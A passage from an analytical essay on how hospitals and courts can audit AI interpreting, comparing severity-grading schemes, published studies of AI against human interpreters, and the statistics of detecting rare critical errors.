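| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but caused no harm |
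| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

(For categories E, F, G and I, the error only has to be one that "may have contributed to" the outcome.)

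The Tylenol error from the California recordings could have fallen into almost any category in this table. If a pharmacist had corrected the instruction before the patient took any tablets, it would probably be a B. If the patient had taken the higher dose for two days and felt fine, it would be a C. If a doctor had ordered blood tests to check the liver, it would be a D, and if the patient had died of liver failure, it would be an I.

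An index of actual harm is better suited to calibrating the weights than to grading an interpreter, because the grade would depend partly on luck and on whether pharmacists caught the errors. If a hospital could follow a few hundred critical errors and record where each one ended up in the index, it could estimate how dangerous critical errors are. Incident reports alone would not be enough, because they cover only errors that somebody noticed.

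Incident reports may also not explain much about why software makes errors. In *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy* (2002), Brixey, Johnson and Zhang tried to classify 71 reports of user errors with infusion pumps using NCC MERP's larger taxonomy, which covers causes as well as outcomes. About four in five reports gave the patient's outcome, but the researchers could code a human cause in only about half, always as "performance deficit". A hospital that logged AI interpreting errors in the same way might learn how many patients were hurt but not whether the software had misheard, mistranslated or mispronounced.

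### Limits that good work elsewhere can't offset

A hospital can set a pass-or-fail limit on critical errors without deciding how many minor errors equal one critical error. If the limit is 5 critical errors per 1,000 visits, A passes and B fails, however few minor errors B makes. The hospital can then use an ordinary weighted score to choose among the systems that pass.

Hussein (2026) argues for limits of this kind in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*. The article, which *Frontiers in Digital Health* posted in October 2026, is about voice assistants that talk to patients directly, not interpreters. Hussein wants developers to state the intended use in advance, have clinicians decide which failures are critical, gather evidence on each kind of risk, and then apply "non-compensatory safety gates", which a system must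 pass no matter how good its average is.

The evidence would cover six areas. Two apply directly to interpreting: whether the system recognises clinically important speech and whether it preserves the patient's meaning. Two more are whether the system recognises risk and can hand over to a human, and whether patients understand what they hear and can act on it. The last two are governance and local clinical knowledge, which an interpreter needs less because it isn't supposed to give advice.

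Hussein illustrates the gates with an imagined assistant that follows up with patients in Somali after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a red flag, a sign that the patient may be in danger, and that failure alone could prevent its deployment. A weighted average could easily hide the problem, since most of what patients say after an operation is routine.

The case is hypothetical, and Hussein calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal, not a validated standard". Hussein also declines to propose universal numerical thresholds, which is sensible given the lack of evidence. But a hospital would most want to know how many missed red flags are too many, and Hussein leaves that unanswered.

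A limit on critical errors alone has other weaknesses. It ignores major errors, so a system with 1 critical error and 5,000 major ones would pass, though a hospital could add a limit for major errors too. More seriously, when the verdict depends on a single label, everyone who wants the system approved has a reason to argue that a critical error was only major. Even rare grading mistakes can change the verdict. If 1 in 1,000 of the errors graded minor are really critical, A has 20 hidden critical errors and B has 10, which raises their totals from 2 and 20 to 22 and 30. A would then fail the limit of 5 as well.

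### What an order of severity can and can't settle

Grades from minor to critical form an ordinal scale, which puts errors in order without measuring how far apart they are. Critics of weighted scores can fairly object that adding up such grades has no meaning. The numbers 1, 5 and 25 preserve the order, but so do 1, 25 and 625. B wins with the first set, but with the second, A scores 33,750 and B scores 35,000, so A wins. Both sets represent the grades equally well, so the result depends on which numbers are chosen.

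Averages have the same problem. In reporting a mean grade of 1.67, Nápoles and colleagues treated the step from "insignificant" to "mildly significant" as equal to the step from the second-highest grade to the highest, although their physicians judged only the order of the grades.

NCC MERP's index uses letters instead of numbers, which discourages people from averaging them. According to NCC MERP, its circular chart gives all nine categories equal area. Even the order is debatable in places. The index ranks a patient whom doctors resuscitate and who recovers completely (category H) as more severely harmed than a patient with a permanent disability (category G), though many people would rather be the first patient.

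The order of severity alone can still settle some comparisons. An auditor can count the critical errors, then the errors that are major or worse, then all errors. A system with lower counts on all three is better under any positive weights that rise with severity. A has fewer critical errors than B (2 against 20) and fewer that are major or worse (502 against 520), but more errors overall (20,502 against 10,520), so the order can't settle this comparison. Because both systems made 500 major errors, B is better only if A's 10,000 extra minor errors outweigh B's 18 extra critical ones.

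Constant small errors can make a visit tiring and leave a patient less willing to ask questions. Someone who prefers B for that reason should say so. Comparing totals of 13,000 and 22,550 lets them choose B without giving that reason.

This is a good reason to report each grade separately, with the number of visits, and to leave the total out or put it second. Separate counts require no weights, and readers can apply their own, but they still have to choose. A hospital that picks B from the counts has in effect decided that a critical error matters less than 556 minor ones. Publishing the tie point next to the counts would make that decision easier to see.

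### Who sets the weights

Weights contain value judgments, and a single score can make those judgments look like measurements. *Preliminary Stage* notes that an error that is critical in one translation project may be minor or neutral in another, so no single scoring scheme suits every project. The project manager is supposed to tailor the scheme to what the client asked for.

translate5, a translation program, offers two ways to divide the work with AI. In one, the AI decides both what is wrong and how much each error costs. In a newer one, the AI only marks the errors, and the score follows from weights that a project manager sets. A reviewer can also delete a mark that is wrong. The newer arrangement is better for an audit, because finding errors is a task that software might learn to do well, while deciding how much a misunderstanding in a consent discussion should cost is not a technical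 question. But it does not give the people who depend on the translation a say.

In a hospital, the manager who chooses the weights may also be responsible for the interpreting budget, and patients might choose different weights. For example, MQM's definition of a critical error puts serious reputational harm in the same grade as serious physical harm. A company may accept that for its marketing brochures, but a patient is unlikely to agree that harm to the hospital's reputation is as bad as liver damage.

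This objection also applies to pass-or-fail limits. Somebody has to decide what counts as a critical error and why the limit should be 5 per 1,000 visits instead of 1 or 50. Under Hussein's procedure, clinicians would judge which failures are critical. They know what a missed symptom can lead to, but they may know less about what it is like to agree to an operation without understanding it. Patients could help define the grades before the audit starts, when nobody knows which system the definitions will favor.

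### When a strict limit makes things worse

The strictest limit is zero critical errors, and both A and B would fail it. So, probably, would most human interpreters over enough visits. The California recordings contained up to four top-grade errors, equivalent to 125 per 1,000 visits, though that grade may have been milder than "critical" and relatives interpreted some of the visits. Even so, a hospital that demanded zero from software and never audited its human interpreters could end up replacing a small known risk with a larger unknown one. (A zero limit is also easier to pass by luck if the auditor checks only a few visits.)

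Suppose the alternative to B at night is a patient's nephew, who would make 60 critical errors per 1,000 visits. Rejecting B would then triple the number of critical errors. If the alternative is A, approving B with the same record would multiply that number by ten.

Comparing an AI interpreter with nothing is harder still. If Hussein's imagined assistant fails its gate and no Somali-speaking nurse is free to make the calls, some patients will get no follow-up. A call never made contains no interpreting errors, so it passes any error limit, but the patient with the red flag is no safer. The gate should block an assistant that would replace a nurse's call. Whether it should also block one where no nurse would call depends partly on whether the assistant's reassurance would lead patients to ignore symptoms that might otherwise have sent them back to the hospital.

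A hospital could instead require an AI interpreter to make no more critical errors than the service the patient would otherwise get. But the hospital could then meet this limit by letting its interpreting service get worse. To prevent that, whoever sets the limit would have to compare the software with the service the hospital could reasonably provide, including qualified interpreters by telephone or video. They would allow comparison with a worse service only for the languages and hours in which the hospital had tried to find an interpreter and failed.

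## How AI interpreters have performed in tests

Very few studies have compared software with trained interpreters on the same medical speech and graded the errors by the harm they could do to a patient. Iris Feinberg of Georgia State University and three colleagues did this in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (August 2026). They took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recorded outpatient visits and left in the "ums". A researcher read each passage into the early 2026 version of Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. The interpreters heard the original recordings. They had completed a four-week course in medical interpreting, but none had national certification.

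Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated every rendering back into English, and two researchers marked each one correct, partially wrong or totally wrong. A clinician with 25 years' experience decided which of the faulty renderings were clinically significant, without knowing the language or whether a person or the app had produced them. The clinician judged it significant when "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning", but not when "cyst" became "swelling".

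The clinician found significant errors in 33.3% of the app's renderings and 4.8% of the interpreters'.

| Language (14 passages each) | Google Translate: clinically significant errors | Interpreters: clinically significant errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All | 28 of 84 | 4 of 84 |

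The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese together and 42.9% for the four less common languages. But 14 passages are too few to say much about any one language. Two errors in 14 Spanish passages, for example, could reflect a true rate from about 2% to 43%.

The results for human interpreters depend heavily on who the interpreters were. There seems to have been only one for each language, and the Amharic interpreter made three of the four significant human errors. A hospital that tested only Amharic would have found that the app and its interpreter performed almost equally well.

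Parts of the design probably helped the app. It interpreted a researcher reading from a transcript instead of a doctor talking to a patient, and it never had to interpret a patient's reply. Other parts could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Back-translation can add errors or hide them. Two researchers agreed well in a trial on 20 renderings (kappa 0.85), but one then coded the app's renderings and the other coded the interpreters'. If one of them was stricter, that would look like a difference between the app and the interpreters. A single clinician made all the severity judgments, so nobody knows whether another would have agreed.

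The published counts also appear inconsistent. The clinician reviewed only renderings that the researchers had marked as wrong, yet the app has more clinically wrong renderings than linguistically wrong ones in both Burmese (8 versus 4) and Swahili (7 versus 5). The most likely explanation is that the linguistic count leaves out renderings marked "partially wrong", a label for errors that did not fundamentally alter the clinical meaning. If so, the clinician found a clinical problem in at least six renderings where the researchers had not.

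The test statistics differ between the abstract and the text. For linguistic and clinical errors, the abstract gives chi-squared values of 19.78 and 45.07, while the text gives 7.12 and 24.00. A larger value means that chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores passages where the app and the interpreter both succeeded or both failed:

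χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and c is the number that only the interpreter got wrong. The app made 24 more clinically significant errors than the interpreters, so b − c is 24, and the result can be 24.00 only if b is 24 and c is 0. The interpreters therefore made no clinically significant errors on passages that the app got right in the same language.

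The abstract's figures match those in the team's March preprint, *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026). The formula gives 45.07 if b is 56, the number of renderings in which the app made no clinically significant error, and c is 4. That looks like a mistake that was corrected in the text but not in the abstract. The app does worse on either calculation, but even the smaller values overstate the certainty because they treat 14 passages in six languages as 84 independent tests.

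### Other systems and other kinds of speech

Google Translate's performance may not predict how well other software performs. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight medical interpreters rated, on a scale of 0 to 5, Japanese translations of real outpatient conversations in Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a median score of 5. Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology, each had a median of 2.

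The study mostly tested text translation, because the researchers typed transcripts into GPT-4o and Google Translate and neither had to recognise speech. They also told GPT-4o who was speaking and in what kind of clinic. An investigator chose the 40 exchanges, out of 2,450, that the interpreters rated. Still, the gap between the two systems is large enough that a hospital shouldn't assume another product would match Google Translate's error rate, which could be higher or lower than the other product's.

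Speech systems built for medicine have had better results than general apps. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier test in which none of three commercial apps was suitable for safe two-way conversation with patients. They tested LingualAI, a chain of speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis developed at their university in Houston. Native speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations in English and Spanish. LingualAI and two certified interpreters interpreted the recordings, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the interpretations from 1 to 5. The clinicians weren't told which were LingualAI's, but they may have recognized its synthetic voice.

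The researchers tested for non-inferiority, with 0.30 points as the largest acceptable gap. LingualAI passed on terminology (an average gap of 0.07), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14). It failed on clarity (0.50), fluency (1.13) and the clinicians' confidence in using it (0.61).

Nobody graded the severity of LingualAI's errors, and an average rating can hide a rare but grave error. The analysis used 38 pairs of ratings for each quality. If LingualAI had tied with the interpreters on 37 of them but made a disastrous error on the last, scoring 1 against 5, the average gap would have been 4/38, or about 0.11. The upper confidence limit would have been about 0.28, and LingualAI would still have passed. Singh and colleagues describe no such error and write that most of the remaining errors concerned delivery. The raters also agreed only modestly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure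 similar to kappa, was 0.31).

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) found that scripted speech is also easier to interpret than unscripted speech. It compared five commercial systems, in the versions available in February 2026, with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting simultaneously from English into Chinese. Two senior interpreters, one of them Ding, weighted each error by its probable effect on a listener. On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the better humans. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, no system came close to the better humans.

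The human interpreters tended to omit or rearrange things while keeping the speaker's overall point. Even the best systems were more likely to distort the meaning or lose track of what the speaker was referring to. Neither recording was medical or legal, but a patient describing pain talks more like an interviewee than like a prime minister giving a speech. LingualAI's score from scripted visits therefore probably overstates how well it would do with real patients.

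Ding's comparison may slightly favor the machines. Ding scored the final text on each system's screen, after any corrections the system had made while the speaker was talking. Ding also concentrates on the best system, reasoning sensibly that users will choose the strongest one, but a hospital has to choose before it knows how the systems will do on its own conversations. Each system interpreted each passage only once, so the best one may also have been partly lucky. On the other hand, the humans had live transcripts on screen for half of their renderings, though the main pattern held with and without the transcripts.

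### What vendors report

Companies that sell AI interpreting have published their own tests, with more favorable results. *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study*, first posted in October 2024 by No Barrier co-founder Heldenberg, compares the company's AI with telephone interpreters from two agencies. The test used 91 sentences from typical conversations between English-speaking doctors and Spanish-speaking patients. Two certified medical interpreters, who did not know the source of each rendering, counted 64 errors by No Barrier, 135 by one agency and 187 by the other. Heldenberg doesn't say what training the telephone interpreters had.

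The result is plausible, and it matters to hospitals that use such agencies. But the raters sorted the errors by type, not severity. No Barrier's lead was largest for omissions, where it made 17 and the agencies made 53 and 70, and smallest for substitutions, where it made 28 and they made 32 and 39. In the California clinic recordings, substitutions were about twice as likely as omissions to receive one of the physicians' top two severity grades. No Barrier's lead on serious errors could therefore be smaller than its lead on all errors. The published scores also don't support the headline claim of 25% higher accuracy. No Barrier averaged 6.38 out of 7 and the agencies 5.59 and 4.93, so its score was about 21% higher than their average.

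Another comparison, which Ding cites, shows how grading can shrink a machine's lead. Ioannidis compared an AI system with a human interpreter on English speeches rendered into Greek. The human made 49 errors and the AI 28, but their rates of major errors were closer, at 1.9 and 1.4 per 1,000 words, because most of the human's errors were omissions. (The AI worked from a written transcript, so the conditions were not equal.)

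Boostlingo's 2026 study, *Measuring AI Interpreting Accuracy*, tested four AI systems but no human interpreters. Two of the systems were Boostlingo's own, one was a commercial rival, and one was SeamlessM4T, a freely available model from Meta. The company split English–Spanish medical audio into 308 utterances, 256 of them from real interpreted conversations, and scored the systems with three automatic metrics. Boostlingo's systems outperformed the other two. The company argues that the metrics mostly agreed, so the result probably doesn't depend on any single one.

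Different metrics can give similar results and still fail to reflect the same dangerous errors. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge the clinical impact of speech recognition errors in conversations between doctors and patients. Word error rate, the usual measure of how many words a recogniser gets wrong, correlated poorly with the clinicians' judgments, as did a range of other metrics. The study covered transcription, but the usual automatic translation scores don't measure the consequences of errors either. Boostlingo includes examples of failures for this reason, and the company accepts in MultiLingual's *Boostlingo’s New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be Measured* that human interpreters "remain essential" in some situations.

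*Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), a Mass General Brigham study of patient preferences, reports on 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients who watched simulated follow-up visits, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human one on video. HIT Consultant (2026) identifies the AI system as No Barrier, and Jeenie (2026), a company that sells video interpreting, says it supplied the human interpreters. The patients liked AI for quick, routine conversations, partly because it was private, but preferred a person for complex or emotional ones.

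That is useful evidence about what patients would accept, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. Watching a simulated visit is also different from relying on an interpreter after one's own operation.

### Accents as well as languages

Translation software can work better for some speakers of a language than for others. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people recorded short requests in English about health or everyday matters, such as booking a taxi. Four open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, translated the 1,738 recordings into written Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about each translation, and bilingual checkers marked their answers. The people who made the recordings then saw the marks and rated how usable the translation was.

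They rated only about half of the translations as usable. White Americans gave an average of 3.87 out of 5, Black Americans 3.48 and native Hindi speakers 3.35. Attanasio and colleagues think the Hindi speakers' scores were lower partly because the software translated them less well. This matters in hospitals where doctors and patients have many different accents. An audit that uses one researcher's voice, as Feinberg and colleagues' test of the app did, could miss such differences in translation quality.

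People rated whether they would use each translation, not how severe its errors were. A translation they would use can still contain a dangerous error, so it is only mildly reassuring that health messages scored higher than everyday ones. No human interpreter translated the same messages for comparison. The systems used models from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones might do better.

### Written discharge instructions

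*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) finds that live speech translation in health care has been studied less than written translation, and that the research is harder to draw conclusions from. Written translation is easier for software, which doesn't have to recognise speech, and for people, who have time to revise. Hospitals can also have someone check a document before the patient reads it. A good score on documents therefore doesn't show that a system can interpret speech, but studies of written translation have used larger samples and often more detailed severity scales.

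*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024. The instructions were translated into four languages. Other professional translators, who did not know whether a person or the AI had produced each translation, scored the translations in 148 sections. Two pediatricians settled the cases where a translator was unsure of the clinical impact.

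The severity scale ran from 1 (harms the patient) through 2 (impairs care) and 3 (delays care) to 5 (no effect). The researchers counted grades 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. One translation scored 1 because it told parents to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding instead of the nasogastric tube. Another scored 2 because it warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation.

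| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with an impactful error: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI and the professionals each made impactful errors in 10 sections. The AI's errors were spread over 8 of the 34 sets of instructions and the professionals' over 4, so the AI's would have reached twice as many families, though that difference could easily be chance. In Somali, nearly every set of instructions from the AI had an impactful error. The hospital trained the software on its own translated documents to improve it, but this helped only with Vietnamese, and Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali, where the need was greatest.

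The professionals made impactful errors too, in more than half of their Chinese instructions. These figures combine errors that harm a patient with errors that only delay care, so they can't show how many would breach a limit on critical errors.

Earlier studies found similar gaps between languages. In 2019 Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) reports that 8% of the Spanish translations in that test were inaccurate and 2% could have caused harm, compared with 19% and 8% of the Chinese ones. Taira's team found that Google Translate was 67.5% accurate for Farsi and 55% accurate for Armenian.

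In 2024 a Boston group tested machine translations of 20 standardized pediatric instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole, according to Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024). The software did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* reports that in Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professionals. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese but did worse in Russian.

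None of these scores shows what a current system can do. Even the studies published in 2026 often used older models. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, for example, tested ChatGPT-4, which produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced some potentially harmful ones. The performance gap between languages has persisted across models, though its size has varied, so a hospital's test of a new system in Spanish may not apply to Somali.

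Professional editing can reduce the risk. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025) compares ChatGPT-4o, professional translators, and professionals editing ChatGPT-4o's drafts, in six languages including Somali and Bengali. Briva-Iglesias reports that the edited drafts were as good as professional translations or better, and much quicker to produce. Live interpreting doesn't allow this kind of editing, because the patient hears each sentence before anyone can correct it.

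### Legal terms without error rates

Nobody appears to have published a severity-graded test of AI interpreting in a live courtroom. The nearest evidence is a review by legal expert Cristina Llop of live machine translations between legal services staff and the people they were helping. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* summarises Llop's findings from February 2025. The software often turned "warrant" into "court order", and a battery charge became "loaded with a case of batteries".

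The "court order" mistake is probably more dangerous than the one about batteries, because a person who hears "court order" may not realise that the police can arrest them. The software also had trouble with pronouns. The Spanish "me maltrata" can mean "he mistreats me" or "she mistreats me", and the software assumed a man. In some restraining-order cases, it was unclear who was accusing whom. Staff and clients sometimes misunderstood each other without realising it.

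Attempts to fix the software introduced new errors. A glossary that defined "address" as a mailing address also affected the translation of "What issue do you want to address?" Llop's team then trained a system on more than 8,000 pairs of expert legal translations. The system improved, but it began to write "petition" instead of "form". A court that corrects its software after an audit would therefore have to test it again. Llop's examples are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how often such errors happen because they don't include the number of errors or the amount of speech they came from.

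The Superior Court in Orange County, California, uses AI for written translation. *Navigating AI in court translation*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes how the court customised Microsoft's Azure translator, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese. Certified translators and interpreters control the quality, the court tracks errors, and the translated documents carry disclaimers. NCSC lists savings and faster work among the benefits but gives no error rates.

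The Seattle results suggest that the court may need to devote more of its checking to Vietnamese. In Seattle, a version of the same Microsoft product made clinically impactful errors in 41% of Vietnamese sections and 7% of Spanish ones. Court documents differ from discharge instructions and the court has customised its system, so its own rates could be quite different. The court could use its error log to measure those rates for documents, but not for hearings, where no translator checks the words before a witness answers.

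### How the comparator changes the verdict

LingualAI matched certified interpreters on meaning, No Barrier made fewer errors than telephone interpreters, and Google Translate did much worse than people with four weeks' training. We can't rank the three systems from these results, because the tests compared them with different groups of people and used different speech and ratings. A hospital choosing between the systems would have to test them on the same conversations.

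Borrowing a human error rate from an older study can be even more misleading. The passages that Feinberg and colleagues used came to about 6,600 words across the six languages, so Google Translate made at least 4.2 clinically significant errors per 1,000 words. Trained interpreters, graded by the same clinician on the same passages, made at least 0.6. (The true rates could be higher, because a passage with several errors counts only once.) Hospital interpreters in Flores's 2003 study made about 5.2 consequential errors per 1,000 words, so a vendor who used that figure instead could claim that the app is as safe as a hospital interpreter.

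None of these tests compared an AI interpreter with a relative or a bilingual receptionist, although those are often the people it would replace. An indirect comparison is possible but weak. Google Translate's rate of significant errors was seven times that of trained interpreters, and in the California visits, ad hoc interpreters made about six times as many serious errors as professionals in the room. Those ratios would make the app and an untrained relative roughly equal in accuracy. But they come from two small studies with different raters, languages and units, and one unusually good or bad relative could have changed the California figure substantially.

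Cost can change whether the realistic comparison for an AI interpreter is a certified interpreter or no interpreter. Singh and colleagues estimate that LingualAI costs 3 or 4 cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a telephone or video interpreter. A clinic that can't pay for an interpreter at every visit might use the software for all visits. That could be an improvement for patients who now get no interpreter, but those who now get a certified one would get less clear interpreting and possibly more errors. An average across all patients could hide that loss.

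Google Translate's Burmese output had clinically significant errors in 8 of the 14 passages, and a patient has no way of knowing which ones. Using it may be riskier than having no interpreter, because a patient who hears a wrong instruction in fluent Burmese may go home and follow it, while one who knows she hasn't understood the doctor can ask again or wait for help.

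## Whether rare severe errors can be found before they do harm

Google Translate's Burmese errors were easy to find because more than half of the test passages contained one. An error that occurs in 1 visit in 1,000 is much harder to catch. A hospital that tests an AI interpreter with that error rate on 100 visits has a 90% chance of finding no such errors. If it then uses the software for 50,000 visits a year, it can expect about 50 critical errors over that year.

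Published tests are often about that small. Martos and colleagues used a power calculation to set their sample size at 148 sections of text. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Claude Sonnet translated a sample of 100 instructions accurately.

### What a clean test rules out

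Suppose a critical error occurs in a share p of visits, and that an error in one visit makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that n visits contain no critical error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

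p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no critical error occurs in n visits, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 100 visits without a critical error, the true rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a critical error in more than 1 visit in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such visits. These have to be whole visits, not utterances. The Cantonese visits that Jackson and colleagues recorded averaged 94 utterances, so 3,000 utterances without a critical error would amount to only about 32 visits, and the upper limit would be about 9%.

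Even a good system can fail such a test. A system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one critical error in 3,000 visits. The hospital would then need about 4,700 visits with no second error to reach the same conclusion.

Comparing two interpreters takes far more. The usual formula for the number of visits in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

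The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a critical-error rate of 1 in 1,000 visits from 1 in 2,000 requires an n of about 47,000 visits per interpreter. The comparison would then be between about 47 critical errors and about 24.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Prompts* that having one expert check 10,000 written translations costs about $49,000. At the same price per utterance, checking 3,000 visits of 94 utterances each would cost about $1.4 million. The real cost could be lower because utterances are often shorter than the passages in their study, or higher because recorded speech takes longer to check than text.

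Hospitals could instead continuously review a small random sample of visits. If they review 1% of visits, they find on average one in every 100 critical errors, whatever the error rate. With 50 critical errors a year, the first discovery would take about two years. Prompt review can't help patients whose visits aren't sampled, but it can still help a patient whose error is found. For example, a nurse who hears the recording the same evening can phone the patient about a wrong dose.

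### Errors that come in clusters

These calculations assume independent visits, but software that mishears a patient once will probably mishear the same patient again. A standard correction multiplies the number of visits by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of visits per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's visits are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone's) to 1 (identical). With 10 visits per patient and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the 3,000 clean visits become about 8,400. If ρ is 1, then 3,000 visits by 300 patients contain only 300 patients' worth of evidence, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

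Accents and topics create larger clusters of errors. Suppose speakers of one dialect account for 2% of a hospital's visits, and the software makes a critical error in 5% of those visits. These errors alone produce a hospital-wide rate of 1 in 1,000, which might look acceptable despite the much higher rate for that group. A test at a clinic that these patients rarely attend would miss the problem. If the software always confuses one drug name with another, nearly all the critical errors could occur in one department.

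### Reviewing the riskiest speech first

An auditor can find more critical errors by concentrating on utterances that involve doses, allergies, negation, numbers, consent or legal warnings. Suppose 80% of critical errors fall in 5% of utterances. Reviewing only those utterances finds 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as many critical errors per utterance as reviewing at random. If a hospital checks 1% of its speech, drawn only from that 5%, it finds about 16% of critical errors, compared with about 1% from a random sample of the same size.

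The raw results then overstate the overall error rate, so the auditor has to reweight them. Suppose a hospital's AI interpreter handles a million utterances a year, and the auditor reviews 10,000 from each group.

| | Risky speech | Other speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utterances in the year | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Utterances reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Critical errors found | 16 | 0 |
| Utterances that each reviewed one represents | 5 | 95 |
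| Estimated critical errors in the year | 80 | 0 |

The estimate is 80 critical errors in a million utterances, or 0.08 per 1,000. Without reweighting, it would be 16 in 20,000, which is ten times as high. But a single critical error in the other speech would add 95 to the estimate and more than double it. Even if the audit finds none there, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 285 critical errors in that speech. The auditor therefore learns much more about errors involving doses and consent than about the total.

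In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) applied this procedure to written translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. Metzger ranked 46,479 machine translations by risk, using signs such as rare vocabulary and disagreement between translations of the same passage. The sample included the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five lower-risk bands. Major errors made up 6.9% of the sample but an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection.

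The 20% of Metzger's translations ranked riskiest contained an estimated 40% of the major errors, or 61% after Metzger improved the ranking. Major errors were therefore two to three times as common in that group as in the translations overall, well short of 16 times. A hospital's list of dangerous topics might do better, because whether an error is critical depends partly on the topic. No one has measured how concentrated critical interpreting errors are, so a hospital would have to start with a random sample.

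Rare words may also be a warning sign of severe errors. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, and failed any passage with a critical error. 43% of translations from a pharmacological text passed, compared with 87% from a text that explained general ideas.

An auditor who looks for risky speech by searching the software's own transcript can miss it, because the transcript may already contain the error. If the recogniser drops the "not" from "do not take", a search for negation will skip that utterance. Searching the translated output as well helps only if the error occurred after speech recognition. It is safer to select whole stretches of the recording, such as everything between the doctor's decision to prescribe and the end of the visit.

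### Stress tests and near misses

Scripted tests can supply high-risk sentences much faster than ordinary visits do. A tester writes pairs of sentences that differ in one crucial detail, such as "fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams", and has many people record them with different accents and background noise. The tester then checks the AI's interpretation of each recording against the script. This puts no patient at risk, and nobody has to transcribe the original speech.

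The failure rate in a stress test isn't the rate in the clinic, but the auditor can convert one into the other by estimating how often the situation arises. If the software confuses the two doses in 1 recording in 200, and one of those doses comes up in 1 visit in 50, the expected rate is

1/200 × 1/50 = 1 in 10,000 visits

This works only if the recordings resemble real speech. Scripts also test only what their writers thought of.

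Before anyone is injured, reviewing near misses can reveal kinds of error that the script writers didn't think of. For example, a pharmacist may query an odd instruction, or a patient may object that she never said she was allergic. The auditor can then write scripts for these errors. There seems to be no published study of how well this works for AI interpreting. Like other incident reports, near misses can't be used to calculate an error rate.

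### Software as the first rater

A language model can read every utterance and pass the suspicious ones to a human. Its usefulness depends on its recall, the share of real errors it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of correct renderings it flags. Many studies instead report precision, the share of flags that mark real errors.

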